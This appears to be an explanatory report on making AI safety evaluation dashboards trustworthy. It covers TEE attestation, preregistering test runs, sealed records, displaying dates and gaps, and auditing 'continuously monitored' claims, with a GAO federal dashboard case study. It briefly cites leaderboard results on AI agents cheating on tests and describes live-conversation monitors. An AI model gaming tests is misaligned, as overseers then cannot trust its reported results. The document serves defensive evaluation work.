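3. The TEE hashes the model, the test code and the test data, and runs the test.
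4. It publishes the result in a public log, with a signed statement that ties the result to the three hashes.
5. When customers use the model later, it runs in a TEE that checks its hash against the log and refuses to start if they differ. Each reply has its own signed statement, which links it to the tested model and the result.

The last step lets customers check that their answer came from the tested model, which addresses the problem of one name leading to different systems. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a design that also covers the system prompt and signs each statement together with a number that the verifier chose.

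Schnabl and colleagues ran their prototype on Amazon's cloud service with a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. They used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks and compared the costs with those of ordinary computing:

| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| TEE on a CPU | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Ordinary CPU, same number of cores | $2.61 | 2.04 |
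| GPU | $0.12 | 202 |

The TEE cost about 48 times as much as the GPU, mostly because it ran on a CPU. If the tile's 200 answers averaged 500 tokens each, the TEE would take about 15 hours to produce them and cost $5.80, compared with 8 minutes and 12 cents on the GPU. Few companies would object to that price. Model size is a bigger obstacle, because the TEE had too little memory for even this small model in its original form. The compressed version scored 51.4% on a knowledge test, while the full-precision version on the GPU scored 58.9%, although the two set-ups also differed in how much text the model could take in. The signed result is therefore evidence about the compressed version, and proving that this version came from the original doesn't show that the two behave alike.

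Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with built-in TEEs could bring the extra cost down to about five times that of ordinary use, but didn't test this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reported in April that the available GPU systems did not yet support work spread over several GPUs, which large models need, though Nvidia had suggested adding this support in its next generation.

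*Attestable Audit* (Imamura, October 2026) extends the idea to secret program code. One TEE audits the code and another turns it into the finished program. Both sign the code's hash, so a customer can link the running program to the audit without seeing either. The working version checks Python scripts for security faults. Imamura only sketches a version for language models, in which the TEE would run a benchmark and sign the score together with the hash of the weights. Both systems are research prototypes, so a publisher couldn't simply buy one and connect it to a dashboard.

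### Who still has to be trusted

Attestation reduces the trust that readers must place in the developer, but they have to trust the chip maker instead, and trust that nobody has extracted a chip's signing key. Imamura cites an attack, TEE.fail, that extracted keys by connecting to the computer's memory with equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attackers could then forge attestations. A developer that tests its own model on its own machines has a motive to forge attestations and the physical access to do it, so Imamura recommends running such audits on a neutral party's hardware, such as a cloud company's. A cloud company that has invested in the developer would be a poor choice.

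The list of expected hashes can also go out of date. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) names the list's freshness as one of the things that determine an attestation's strength. If the list still includes a version with a known security hole, a system running that version will pass. When someone finds a flaw in the secure hardware itself, the maker can revoke the affected version. Under Imamura's scheme, certificates issued on that version then fail, and the developer has to rerun the audits even though the model hasn't changed. A hardware flaw should therefore be one of a result's invalidation triggers.

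Attestation covers only what the TEE measures, so a content filter on another server can change without affecting the hash. Within the measured part, even a harmless change produces a new hash. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that all of this requires the provider's cooperation, and that the systems for managing keys at commercial scale don't yet exist for AI services.

### Signed false data is still false

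Suppose an employee types "0 of 200 harmful" into a file without running a test. The developer can hash the file, sign it, get a timestamp and add it to a public log. These steps make the false result harder to alter, but they don't reveal that it is false. Every check will pass, because the file is unchanged, the developer did sign it and it did exist by that date.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes AFTUNE, a system that checks both the stored data and the computation behind it. Comparing hashes shows that nobody has altered the stored data, but not that the provider ran the computation honestly. AFTUNE therefore also repeats parts of the computation inside a TEE and compares the results with the stored ones. The customer chooses which parts to check, so the provider can't prepare only those. An auditor of a dashboard could likewise rerun 20 of the 200 prompts on the recorded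 configuration. The new answers will differ somewhat from the recorded ones unless the settings remove all randomness, but invented answers should stand out if the sample is large enough.

A TEE would stop the staff member from typing in the zero, because the attested code has to produce the result. But it wouldn't correct a faulty grader. The grading code that reported falls for a motionless robot would have reported the same falls inside a TEE, with a valid signature, so people still have to read some of the answers.

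### Register runs before they start

A developer can run ten honest tests, attest all of them and publish only the best. Imamura accepts that his certificates don't prevent this, because each one proves that a particular audit gave a particular result, not that "no audit ever failed".

Medicine faced a similar problem with unpublished trials and responded by requiring researchers to register them in advance. ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000, now has over half a million entries. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) argues that AI experiments need preregistration even more, because another attempt takes seconds and costs pennies. Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, a tendency to let an earlier number influence an estimate, in 2,430 versions of one experiment. The versions differed in the model, the prompt, the treatment of outliers and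 other choices. Some showed strong anchoring, some none and some the reverse, so a researcher could have supported any of these conclusions by choosing which versions to report.

For a dashboard, the developer can register each run beforehand with a short entry in an append-only log. The entry should give the run number, the configuration, the test set, the grader, the number of prompts and the rule for excluding answers. Vaccaro would also have researchers disclose how many prompts and models they tried during development. After each registered run, the developer has to log an outcome, even if the run crashed.

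The tile's record gives its run number as 4, so a reader can look up the others. Suppose the log contains these entries:

| Run | Registered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 February | Completed: 9 of 200 harmful |
| 2 | 25 February | Stopped before grading: wrong filter version |
| 3 | 27 February | None logged |
| 4 | 1 March | Completed: 3 of 200 harmful |

The tile shows only run 4. If runs 1 and 4 tested the same configuration, their combined result is 12 harmful answers in 400, or 3%, which is twice the displayed rate. Leaving out run 2 is acceptable because the developer stopped it before anyone knew the score. The omission of run 3 is unexplained, and the reader should ask for the reason. Without registration, the developer could have labeled the published run as run 1, and outsiders would not have known about the others.

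The developer could still run tests in secret and register only when it expects a good result. An outside body can make this much less useful by choosing new prompts after each registration. In the earlier example of a system that gives harmful answers to 5% of prompts, the lowest of ten runs averaged about 2.6%. If the developer has to register one run before it receives new prompts, and then has to publish the result, the expected result is 5% no matter how many tests it ran in secret.

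Some evidence from other fields suggests that registration works. Vaccaro cites studies in which preregistered research reported smaller effects and more null results. Less selective reporting could explain this, though researchers who register may also differ in other ways from those who don't. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that registration can make projects longer and more stressful, although researchers who had used it generally recommended it.

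AI research venues did not require registration when *Reproducibility* appeared. On the Evaluation Cards site, the field for a registration link was empty for every benchmark, so readers can't use the site to count unreported runs. The field is new, though, and some evaluators may have registered their tests elsewhere.

### Records that have to stay secret

Hazardous test items have to stay secret, and few developers will publish the weights of a commercial model. The rest of the record can still be public, with a hash in place of each confidential file.

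A developer can seal a record by publishing a hash of the prompts and answers on the day of the test and keeping the files private. If a regulator or court asks for the files a year later, it can use the hash to check whether they are the originals. Short or predictable contents can be guessed from the hash. For example, a file that contains only the number of harmful answers in 200 has just 201 possible values, so anyone could hash all of them and find the match. Adding a long random number to the file before hashing prevents this, as long as the number stays secret until the developer discloses the record.

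The method for finding one record among 1,024 also works for test items. If the developer adds a different random number to each of the 200 prompts and publishes the root of their hashes, it can later reveal one harmless prompt and use eight hashes to prove that it belonged to the test. That prompt may not be typical, because the developer chose it.

A trusted reviewer can read a random sample of the real items, check the grader's verdicts and sign a statement about what the sample contained. Readers then depend on the reviewer's competence and independence, so the record should name the reviewer and state who paid for the review. It should also list what the reviewer was able to see, because someone who saw only the final table can't vouch for the answers.

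If the developer and the reviewer don't trust each other, they can use a trusted execution environment (TEE). *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that a regulator could test a model this way without access to the model, and the developer would learn nothing about the tests. But if the test code returns only a total, as it does in the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues, nobody can check the answers for grading errors. The two sides would need to agree beforehand on a sample of answers that a cleared reviewer may see.

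Sealed files also have to be preserved. If the developer loses the 200 answers, or deletes them under a routine policy after 90 days, nobody can check them against the published hash. A second copy held by the reviewer or another custodian, encrypted if necessary, protects against accidental loss and against a developer that deliberately withholds the file. The copy should be kept at least as long as anyone may rely on the result, which can be years after the tile has expired if the result supports a safety claim in a contract or a regulatory filing.

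## Show dates, gaps and corrections on the page

The full record of a test can be linked from its tile, but many readers never open the link. The tile therefore has to show the few facts that would stop someone from relying on an old, incomplete or corrected result. Public dashboards differ a lot in how many of these facts they show.

### Seven public dashboards

The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, runs an AI Dashboard with a Risk Index. The index averages six tests of high-risk behaviour on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer, according to the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, which announced it. Claude Opus 4.5 had the safest score at launch, 33.6. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, ranks models by how much an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. Its launch article, *Introducing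 the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), covers four models.

The table compares these two with five dashboards from earlier sections, including EuroSafeAI's Systemic Risk Index. Each row is based on the page listed in its second column, as of the first week of December 2026. "Not given" means that this page lacks the information, though the dashboard itself may provide it.

| Dashboard | Page and date | Test date | Model version | Grader version | Update promise | Change log | Raw data | Missing results |
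|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan tracker | Front page, 3 December 2026 | On each chart | Model name | Not given | Tests each new release | Yes | Chart data; test items private | Counts of models and results |
| OpenAI evaluations hub | Copy of 14 May 2025 | Not given | Not given | Unnamed automatic grader | "Periodically" | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| OpenAI Deployment Safety | Front page, undated, and GPT-6.2 card, 17 November 2026 | Publication date only | Model name | Not given | Not given | On the GPT-6.2 card | Not given | Not given |
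| Center for AI Safety dashboard | Launch newsletter, late 2025 | Not given | Model name | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| FAR.AI leaderboard | Launch article, 29 July 2026 | Not given | Model name | Not given | As new models ship | Not given | Technical report | A lower limit on cost |
| EuroSafeAI index | Paper by Emmerson and colleagues, 2026 | Not given | Model name | Two named models, undated | None, but others can rerun it | Not given | Code, data and results | Promises to show them |
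| Forecasting Research Institute AIRO | Project page, September 2026 | None: forecasts, not tests | Not applicable | Not applicable | Weekly | Not given | Reasons and sources for forecasts | Not given |

Of these pages, only Gray Swan's directs readers to a measurement date. None gives a dated model name that would let a customer check for a match. EuroSafeAI is strongest on raw data and AIRO on regular updates, so a dashboard can do very well in one area and poorly in another.

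The date beside a Gray Swan model report is easy to misread. The report on GPT-6.2 Astra is dated 17 November, the day OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Gray Swan launched its tracker on 1 December, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), so 17 November is probably not the day the report first appeared there. It could be the day the model was released or the day it was tested. Readers need the date on the chart to tell which.

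The date of OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025) is the hardest to establish. A copy at another web address is marked "Last updated: May 14, 2025", the day the hub launched. According to the copy, system cards give results when a model launches, while the hub was supposed to share them "on an ongoing basis". The copy also describes the results as a subset of OpenAI's tests, intended only as a snapshot. It is good evidence of what OpenAI promised in May 2025, but it can't establish what is on the official page now.

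OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (October 2025) still listed the hub's official address. By late summer 2026, OpenAI's main safety page was directing readers to the Deployment Safety site, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' pages. Neither fact shows whether OpenAI has updated the hub. Anyone citing the hub should open its official page and record the date on it and the date of the visit.

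The Deployment Safety site puts a publication date on its individual cards, such as 7 October on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), but most entries in the front page's list have no date. One copy of that list includes an addendum of 29 October but not the GPT-6.2 card of 17 November, so it was probably made between those dates. A reader has to work this out from the titles.

### What readers take from a page

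EuroSafeAI's index exposes more of its evidence than most dashboards, so its user study gives some idea of how far that helps. In the study by Emmerson and colleagues, the 21 participants rated 13 statements from 1 to 5. These are six of them, shortened:

| Statement | People who chose 4 or 5 |
|---|---|
| I understand what the score represents | 20 |
| I can easily find the sources, methods and limitations | 15 |
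| I can read the grades without relying on colour | 13 |
| I can tell a missing measurement from a poor result | 12 |
| The page makes clear that one score can't prove an organisation "safe" | 12 |
| I understand what the score does not represent | 10 |

So at least ten people were confident about what the score meant but not about what it left out. This is dangerous for a safety score because readers who feel sure of the number have little reason to click further.

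This small, self-rated sample can't support precise percentages. Even in a random sample, 10 out of 21 would be compatible with a true share of readers anywhere from about 26% to 70%. The study had no comparison group with a plainer page, so it can't show that the extra controls and links helped. None of the 13 statements concerned dates, so the study didn't test whether readers notice that a result is old.

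Public health has had similar problems on a larger scale. Ivanković, Barbazza and colleagues (2021), in *Features Constituting Actionable COVID-19 Dashboards*, assessed 158 public dashboards from 53 countries in July 2020. About a quarter (39) did not report their data sources, and only 31 included text explaining the quality and meaning of the data. Most of the publishers were government authorities working in an emergency, but the findings suggest that publishers leave out sources and explanations even when the subject is serious and the audience is huge.

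### The test date beside the number

The test date should be on the same line as the result, as in "3 of 200, tested 2 March". When the date is in the footer, people copy numbers out of the dashboard without it. The summary at the top of Faisal's news report gives Gray Swan's cheating rates for two models, 0.8% and 62.8%, with no measurement date beside either.

The date also needs a verb to show what happened that day. "Tested 2 March" is clear, while "updated 10 April" leaves the reader unsure what changed. A label such as "fresh" is worse because it replaces the reader's own judgement. OpenTrain, a website that catalogues AI research, puts the label "Fresh" beside the date 13 April 2026 on its page about the paper *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. That is the date OpenTrain's software last extracted information from the paper, not the date anyone tested a model. The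 same page labels its other data "Stale" and lists a confidence of 0.15 for the "fresh" extraction.

Publishers should print the date, not only an age. If a build script writes "2 days old" into a static page, the page will still show that a month later. The reader's browser can calculate the age on each visit, and the printed date remains correct in a screenshot.

The sample size belongs on the same line. Faisal reports that Gray Swan's cheating test has 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. If every scenario had one variant and no runs were missing, there would be 125 runs, and every score would be a multiple of 0.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% would then be a single run. But GPT-6.2 Sol scored 1.1%, which isn't a multiple, so either some scenarios have more variants or some runs are missing. A count beside each percentage would show how many runs it is based on.

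### "Unknown" after expiry

When a result expires, or a trigger ends its validity early, the tile should turn grey and show the word "unknown". Both the colour and the word matter, because eight of the 21 people in EuroSafeAI's study did not feel confident reading the grades without colour, and some readers can't distinguish red from green.

A grey tile should also show when and why the result became unknown, since "unknown since 20 March: model updated" means the model needs a new test, while "unknown since 09:00: no data" means an engineer needs to investigate the missing data.

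If a tile on a static page changes colour only when the software rebuilds the page, a failed build job leaves it green indefinitely after the result expires. It is safer to store the expiry date in the page and have the browser compare it with today's date. The browser can't detect a model update this way, so the publisher's system still has to send that information. Printing "valid until 1 April" on the tile lets readers check the date themselves if both mechanisms fail.

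### Missing and excluded results

A blank space can mean that nobody ran the test, that the run crashed, that the test doesn't apply or that the publisher is withholding the result. The page should use different words for each. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a table of what AI companies disclose, has a row for whether a company ran its final safety evaluations on the version it released. Where the documents don't answer this, the table prints "Not Mentioned", which makes the gap as visible as an answer would be.

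Four of the scores used by the data service GDELT Cloud don't exist for conflict events, so the service omits them there instead of showing a misleading zero. But a user who filters conflict events by one of these scores gets an empty list and a success code, and could conclude that there were no serious events. A dashboard can avoid both mistakes by showing "not tested".

Readers also can't guess what a gap in a chart means. In Prometheus, it means measurements stopped. In the trend chart on F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, which ranks models by security, it means none of a provider's models made that month's top ten, so the provider may have been tested and done badly. One sentence is enough to explain this, and F5 Labs puts it above the chart.

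Coverage can be uneven even on a careful site like Gray Swan's. Its front page has reports on 78 models, but the chemical misuse test covers 54 and the cheating test covers 20. GPT-6.2 Astra has 16 results and Gemini 4 Neon has 8. The previews of those two models show chemical and biological misuse scores, while the preview of Gemini 4 Hydrogen shows sycophancy and "dark patterns" (manipulative design) instead, so a reader can't tell from it whether Hydrogen has taken the misuse tests. For a November contest, the page gives the number of tested models as 26 but ranks 24, and doesn't explain the difference beside the numbers.

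When a search finds nothing, the correct result is a limit. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that an attacker using its method would need to spend more than $14,000 to find one. The figure for Grok 4.5 was $58. Showing "more than $14,000" is much better than showing "unbreakable" or a blank, because readers can see how hard FAR.AI looked.

Results that a publisher excludes from an overall score can stay on the page too. EuroSafeAI gives Anthropic's models 85.7 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, the average of 94.4 and 77.0 on two tests. A third test, of hazardous knowledge, appears below them with a score of 8.1 and the label "diagnostic", which means it doesn't count toward the average. Including it would lower the average to 59.8. Because the page shows the excluded score, readers who disagree with the exclusion can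 recalculate the average themselves.

### Averages over unlike tests

Suppose the developer of the invented tile also tests whether attackers can hijack the model. On 5 April, attacks on the new version succeed 9 times in 200, or 4.5%. An overall "failure rate" that averaged this with the old version's 1.5% from 2 March would be 3%, a rate that no version of the model has ever had.

Combining results from different dates is a problem when the configuration changed between tests. If an organisation runs a model on its own machines and can show that nothing changed, it can reasonably combine a March result with an April one. The publisher usually can't show this for a hosted model, so the safe default is to average only results from the same testing period and model version. If the publisher still wants a broader total, it should give the date of the oldest test included.

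Missing tests also distort an average. Suppose a model scores 20, 30, 30, 40, 40 and 60 on an index like the Center for AI Safety's, which has six tests and gives safer models lower scores. Its average is 36.7. If the last test crashes, the average falls to 32 when the software uses only the other five results, or to 26.7 when it counts the crash as zero. Either way, the model looks safer. The page should show no average until the sixth result arrives, or compare all models on the five tests they have in common.

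### Corrections and old values

HAL's maintainers put notes beside wrong numbers and left the numbers in place, so people who copy those numbers still copy the errors. A corrected value should replace the old one, and the page should show the old value beside it in smaller type, along with the date and reason for the correction.

A change log collects these corrections for the whole page. It should separate changes to results from changes to the test and changes to the layout. One entry on Gray Swan's front page, from 2 December, covers new results for a model, a credit to Meta and "chart updates". The last item could mean new colours or new values. Android Developers' *Changelog*, which covers model benchmarks rather than safety, groups its entries under headings such as "New models", "Archived models" and "New updates". On 8 July 2026 it recorded a move to a different test framework, along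 with the addition of Claude Fable 5 and the archiving of Claude Opus 4.6. Readers comparing a June score with a July score can see that the test software changed in between.

Trend lines need a visible break where the measurement changes. Otherwise, readers may think the model itself changed. In one monthly edition in 2026, F5 Labs reported that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models had lost 10 to 18 points, with the 27B model falling from 88.06 to 77.09. These are open-weight models, so the published weights could not have changed. A harder set of attacks or a different host would be a more plausible explanation than a less secure model.

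Outsiders sometimes keep a change log when the publisher doesn't. ConductAtlas recorded that OpenAI had removed several linked system cards and technical reports from the list on its safety page and added a "Load more" button. The documents may still have been available through that button, and ConductAtlas rated the change as low in severity. But a reader who returned for one of those reports would not have known that the list had changed. A "Report an error" link, like the one Gray Swan provides, also lets outsiders tell the publisher about mistakes.

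### The tile redrawn

On 12 April, the original tile is green and shows 1.5%, 3 of 200 and "updated 10 April". With the same facts, it should look more like this:

```
HARMFUL ANSWERS                              UNKNOWN (grey)

No test of the current version. Model updated 20 March.

Last result:  3 of 200 (1.5%), tested 2 March, old version
Rescored:     7 of 200 (3.5%), 1 April, same answers, new grader
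Runs:         4 registered, 2 completed, 1 stopped, 1 unexplained

Full record  |  All runs  |  Change log  |  Report an error
```

The largest text on the tile is the notice that nobody has tested the model now in use, because readers most need to know that. The old result stays on the tile for anyone who used the old version. Both counts appear because nobody has yet read the four answers on which the graders disagree. Once people have read them, the tile can show one corrected figure, and the other can move to the change log.

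The line about runs brings up the awkward result of run 1. If that run used the same configuration as run 4, the last result should be the combined 12 of 400 under the old grader. The page build date has been removed, but it can go in the footer, where readers will not mistake it for a test date.

### The burden on readers

The redrawn tile has several times as many words as the original, and people skim dashboards. It would be unworkable on a large site like Gray Swan's, where 78 models and 17 benchmarks could fill 1,326 tiles and nobody would read six lines on each. EuroSafeAI's study also gives this objection some support, because many participants remained unsure of the score's limits on a page built to explain them.

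Most of the extra text can go behind a click, however. A cell in a large table needs only the result, the number of answers and the test date, such as "3/200, 2 Mar". An expired cell needs less, since "unknown" replaces the number. Automatic expiry is better than a warning mainly because the publisher decides once whether a result still holds, under a rule anyone can inspect, instead of leaving every reader to compare dates and decide.

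If a third of a page's tiles are grey, readers may stop paying attention to it, and the publisher may lengthen its validity periods or call major updates minor to make the page look better. The change log should therefore include every change to an expiry rule. A page with a lot of grey may look bad, but it accurately shows how much testing is out of date.

Nobody has shown how many labels are too many for an AI risk dashboard, but a publisher can test this with a small experiment. It can show the old tile to one random group of readers and the new tile to another, then ask both groups whether the model now in use has passed the test. With about 93 readers in each group, the publisher would have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in correct answers from 50% to 70%. It could also repeat the experiment with one line removed at a time to find out which lines readers use.

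## Audit a claim of continuous assurance

Some publishers go further than dating their results and describe a system as "continuously monitored". This claim of continuous assurance means that someone checks the system's safety on an ongoing basis and that its displayed status is current. An auditor can test the claim only if some observation would prove it false, and the usual wording doesn't specify one.

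Accountants have the same difficulty with "continuous auditing". According to the finance magazine CFO, the Institute of Internal Auditors defined it as auditing on a "more continuous or continual basis" without explaining what "more" meant. In the same article, Miklos Vasarhelyi, an expert at Rutgers University, describes it as an audit that happens immediately or soon after an event.

US guidance on computer security is more exact. Dempsey, Chawla and colleagues (2011), in *Information Security Continuous Monitoring (ISCM) for Federal Information Systems and Organizations*, define continuous monitoring as maintaining ongoing awareness of security, weaknesses and threats to support decisions about risk. "Continuous" means often enough to support those decisions. They add in a footnote that "data collection, no matter how frequent, is performed at discrete intervals". By this definition,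 monthly checks can be continuous if the system is stable, but even hourly checks may be too infrequent if it changes quickly.

### Collecting data, retesting and staying valid

A publisher who writes "continuously monitored" may have any of these in mind:

| Meaning | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous data collection | A monitor scores live conversations every minute | Whether the monitor would flag a harmful one |
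| Scheduled retesting | The developer runs 200 prompts on the first of each month | Whether the system changes between tests |
| Continuous validity | At every moment, the displayed status has evidence that still applies | Whether the tests cover the right hazards |

Readers of a green tile need continuous validity, but continuous data collection is the easiest to advertise. In the invented example, the developer could have monitored live conversations every minute in March and April while the tile showed a result for a model that customers no longer used.

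Continuous validity doesn't require constant testing. Srivastava writes that evidence has "a validity period, not a refresh rate". One test a month can be enough if the validity period is at least a month, nothing relevant changes between tests, and the tile would turn grey if something did.

### A claim that can fail

Suppose that the developer now runs 100 assistants for business customers and has a tile for each of five hazards, which makes 500 tiles. It could replace "continuously monitored" with this:

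> From 1 July to 31 December, every assistant open to customers has a tile for each of the five hazards listed below. A tile shows a rate only if the rate comes from at least 200 new answers, collected from the current configuration in the past 30 days. Otherwise the tile turns grey within one hour. At most 1% of the tiles that show a rate may break this rule at any time, and at most 10% of all tiles may be grey. If the page exceeds either limit, the developer removes the words "continuously monitored" the same day and publishes the cause within five working days.

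The claim specifies the systems, the hazards, the maximum age of a result, the permitted failures and the consequence of a breach. "New answers" excludes stored ones. "The configuration now in use" means that a result stops being valid when the model is updated, even if the result is only in its second day.

The limit on grey tiles is easy to forget, but without it the developer could stop testing altogether and keep its promise, because a page with 500 grey tiles would still show the age of its evidence accurately.

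Committing to specific numbers matters more than which numbers a publisher chooses. A publisher that can only manage 90 days and 5% should promise that, so that customers can decide whether it meets their needs.

### The audit, step by step

Before the audit starts, the auditor and the developer should agree on what counts as a stale tile. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, recommends registering the questions, measures and criteria for success before anyone knows the results. The auditor can then work in this order:

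1. List every system and every expected result. The list should come from deployment records, customer contracts and bills, because a sample of tiles can't reveal a tile that doesn't exist. If the records show 104 assistants, the page should have 520 tiles, and the 20 missing ones break the claim.
2. Choose tiles with a random number generator. Save a copy of each as it appears on the page, with the time.
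3. Trace each tile to its raw logs. Find the test date, count the answers and check the provider's usage record to confirm that the model produced them then.
4. Recompute the score. Count the grader's verdicts, apply the stated formula and have people read some of the answers.
5. Compare the tested configuration with the deployed one, including the system prompt, tools, filters and settings as well as the model version.
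6. Disconnect a data feed, and time how long the tile takes to turn grey.
7. Insert a known failure, and time how long the page and the staff take to respond.

The last two steps add timing to the tests for substituted data described earlier. Srivastava would also test safety controls during partial outages, under heavy load and when the monitor is not working.

For the known failure, the auditor needs to time each stage separately. Suppose at 10:00 the auditor sends a harmless test conversation that the monitor should flag. The monitor flags it at 10:01, the page turns red at 10:55 when the software next rebuilds it, and an employee opens the alert at 13:20. The developer could truthfully advertise detection within one minute, but nobody could have acted on the alert for more than three hours. The sample claim sets no time limit for staff to respond, so the developer should add one that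 is short enough for them to act before serious harm occurs.

One successful drill is weak evidence that the alarm is reliable. Even if it works in ten drills out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate starts at 69%.

### How many tiles to check

If a share p of the tiles is stale, the chance that a random sample of n tiles contains no stale ones is about (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

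upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the auditor finds no stale tiles in a sample of 60, the upper bound on the stale share is 4.9%. The auditor can then support a claim that at least 95% of tiles are current, but not the developer's claim of 99%. If 3% of the tiles were stale, three times the share the developer's claim allows, a sample of 60 would still contain no stale tiles about 16% of the time.

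| Claim | Tiles needed, with none stale |
|---|---|
| At least 90% are current | 29 |
| At least 95% are current | 59 |
| At least 99% are current | 299 |
| At least 99.9% are current | 2,995 |

Srivastava gives a bound of 6.0% for no failures in 60 because he uses a two-sided interval. An auditor should state whether the report uses a one-sided or two-sided interval.

The table works for a page of any size, but a small page needs fewer checks. If all 500 tiles show a rate, 196 clean ones are enough to support a claim of 99%, because the auditor has seen a large part of the page. On a page with 40 tiles, one stale tile is 2.5% of the page, so the auditor may as well check them all.

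Finding one stale tile in 299 raises the upper bound to 1.6%. The audit then doesn't support the 99% claim, though it doesn't prove the claim false. An auditor who wants to allow for one failure needs to sample 473 tiles and has to choose that number beforehand. Adding tiles after a failure until the result looks acceptable would make the stated confidence wrong.

The choice of tiles has to be random too. Dempsey and colleagues warn that other ways of sampling can introduce bias. An auditor can still look at tiles that seem suspicious, but should report them separately.

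A sample of 299 tiles from one morning supports a claim only about that morning. To test a claim about six months, the auditor can have a script save the page every hour, then choose both the tile and the hour at random for each check. This can still miss a short failure that affects every tile. If every tile were stale for one whole day out of the 184, only 0.5% of the saved tiles would be stale, and a sample of 299 would miss them all about 20% of the time. Such a day would badly break the developer's promise about "any time", so the auditor should also look for long gaps in the logs of tests and page builds.

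### Independent auditors and unannounced checks

The people who run the dashboard can do most of these checks themselves, but they may have reasons to overlook a problem. Srivastava grades independence in four levels:

| Level | Who produces the evidence |
|---|---|
| I0 | The team that builds or runs the system |
| I1 | A separate team with the same managers |
| I2 | An independent department with its own reporting line |
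| I3 | An outside body with no commercial dependence on the outcome |

A higher level makes evidence more trustworthy but not necessarily correct. An outside auditor may also see less than an internal one. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) points out that internal auditors already work inside the company's security perimeter, so the company can more easily show them logs and other sensitive material. Without such access, an auditor can offer only limited assurance and should explain how the missing evidence affects the conclusion.

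An outside auditor who hopes for repeat business may also be reluctant to report failures. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends standard contract terms, partly so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. It also proposes an oversight body, similar to the one for financial auditors in the US, that inspects auditors and can withdraw their credentials. The developer should be able to correct factual errors in a draft report and have its objections recorded.

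Advance notice can ruin a freshness test. If the developer knows that the audit is on 15 September, it can retest all 100 assistants on 14 September, and the auditor will find 500 tiles that are one day old. The contract can instead name a period, such as July to December, and let the auditor choose the day. For a disconnection test on the live page, a few senior staff need to know in advance so that nobody mistakes it for an attack, but the people who would normally respond should not be told.

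### The federal IT Dashboard

An outside auditor has checked the ratings on a dashboard in another field, the US government's IT Dashboard, which is a public website about major federal technology projects. Each agency's chief information officer (CIO) rates the risk of its projects, and the site shows the ratings as green, yellow or red. GAO's *IT Dashboard* (2016), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, compared 95 of these ratings at 15 agencies with its own assessments.

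GAO used the ratings for April 2015, the month its audit began, to minimize the audit's influence on them. It agreed with 22 of them, saw more risk than the agency in 60 and less in 13. Of the 61 projects the agencies rated green, GAO rated 10 green, 28 yellow and 23 red.

Agencies had not updated 40 of the 95 ratings that month. GAO's figures can be broken down like this:

| Ratings in April 2015 | Number | GAO agreed |
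|---|---|---|
| Updated that month | 55 | 17 (31%) |
| Not updated, Department of Defense | 25 | 4 (16%) |
| Not updated, other agencies | 15 | 1 (7%) |
| All | 95 | 22 (23%) |

Agreement was more common for updated ratings, but the agencies differed in other ways, so the table can't show how much of the gap was due to the ratings' age. The Department of Defense, for instance, rated its projects on a more tolerant scale. When GAO used the department's next ratings, from June, matches rose from 4 to 10, which suggests that delay was part of the problem.

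GAO disagreed with 38 of the 55 recently updated ratings, so a recent update was not enough to make a rating reliable. Some agencies checked whether a project had a list of its risks but not how serious those risks were. An AI dashboard could likewise report every month that a developer has a safety process without measuring how the model behaves.

GAO's assessments could also be wrong. GAO scored each project mainly from the project's own list of risks, gave serious risks much more weight, and marked the project down for problems such as delays and cost overruns. CIOs sometimes knew things that GAO didn't. Officials at the Department of Homeland Security said that managers might exaggerate a risk to get attention, which would make GAO's assessment too pessimistic.

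Of the 17 agencies whose procedures GAO examined, 13 required updates at least monthly. Education updated every two months, Social Security every quarter and Defense every six months. Homeland Security reviewed red projects monthly, yellow ones quarterly and green ones every six months. Homeland Security's schedule directs attention to known problems, but a project wrongly rated green can keep that rating for six months.

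Agencies gave various reasons for the missing April updates. Agriculture was changing software, and errors at Health and Human Services kept two updates from appearing. Education updated a rating only if the project had changed enough, so readers couldn't tell whether anyone had checked a rating that stayed the same. The Environmental Protection Agency thought a review was pointless because its project was changing, although old ratings are least reliable when a project is changing.

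Twelve agencies broadly accepted GAO's recommendations or didn't comment on them. The other three disagreed with at least one. Defense and Homeland Security defended their update schedules, and the Environmental Protection Agency said its ratings already reflected risk. Health and Human Services agreed but noted that it had replaced the method GAO criticised. The ratings GAO examined were 14 months old when it published its report in June 2016.

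GAO has since closed all 25 recommendations as implemented, but part of the improvement came from a looser rule. The Office of Management and Budget, which runs the dashboard, began requiring monthly updates in June 2015, after the ratings in the audit were made, and later dropped the requirement. GAO then checked whether projects had been updated in at least two months of a year. Homeland Security met this standard for 82 of 97 projects, and four had no update at all. If an AI dashboard's freshness limit were loosened, the dashboard could likewise start to meet it without more frequent testing.

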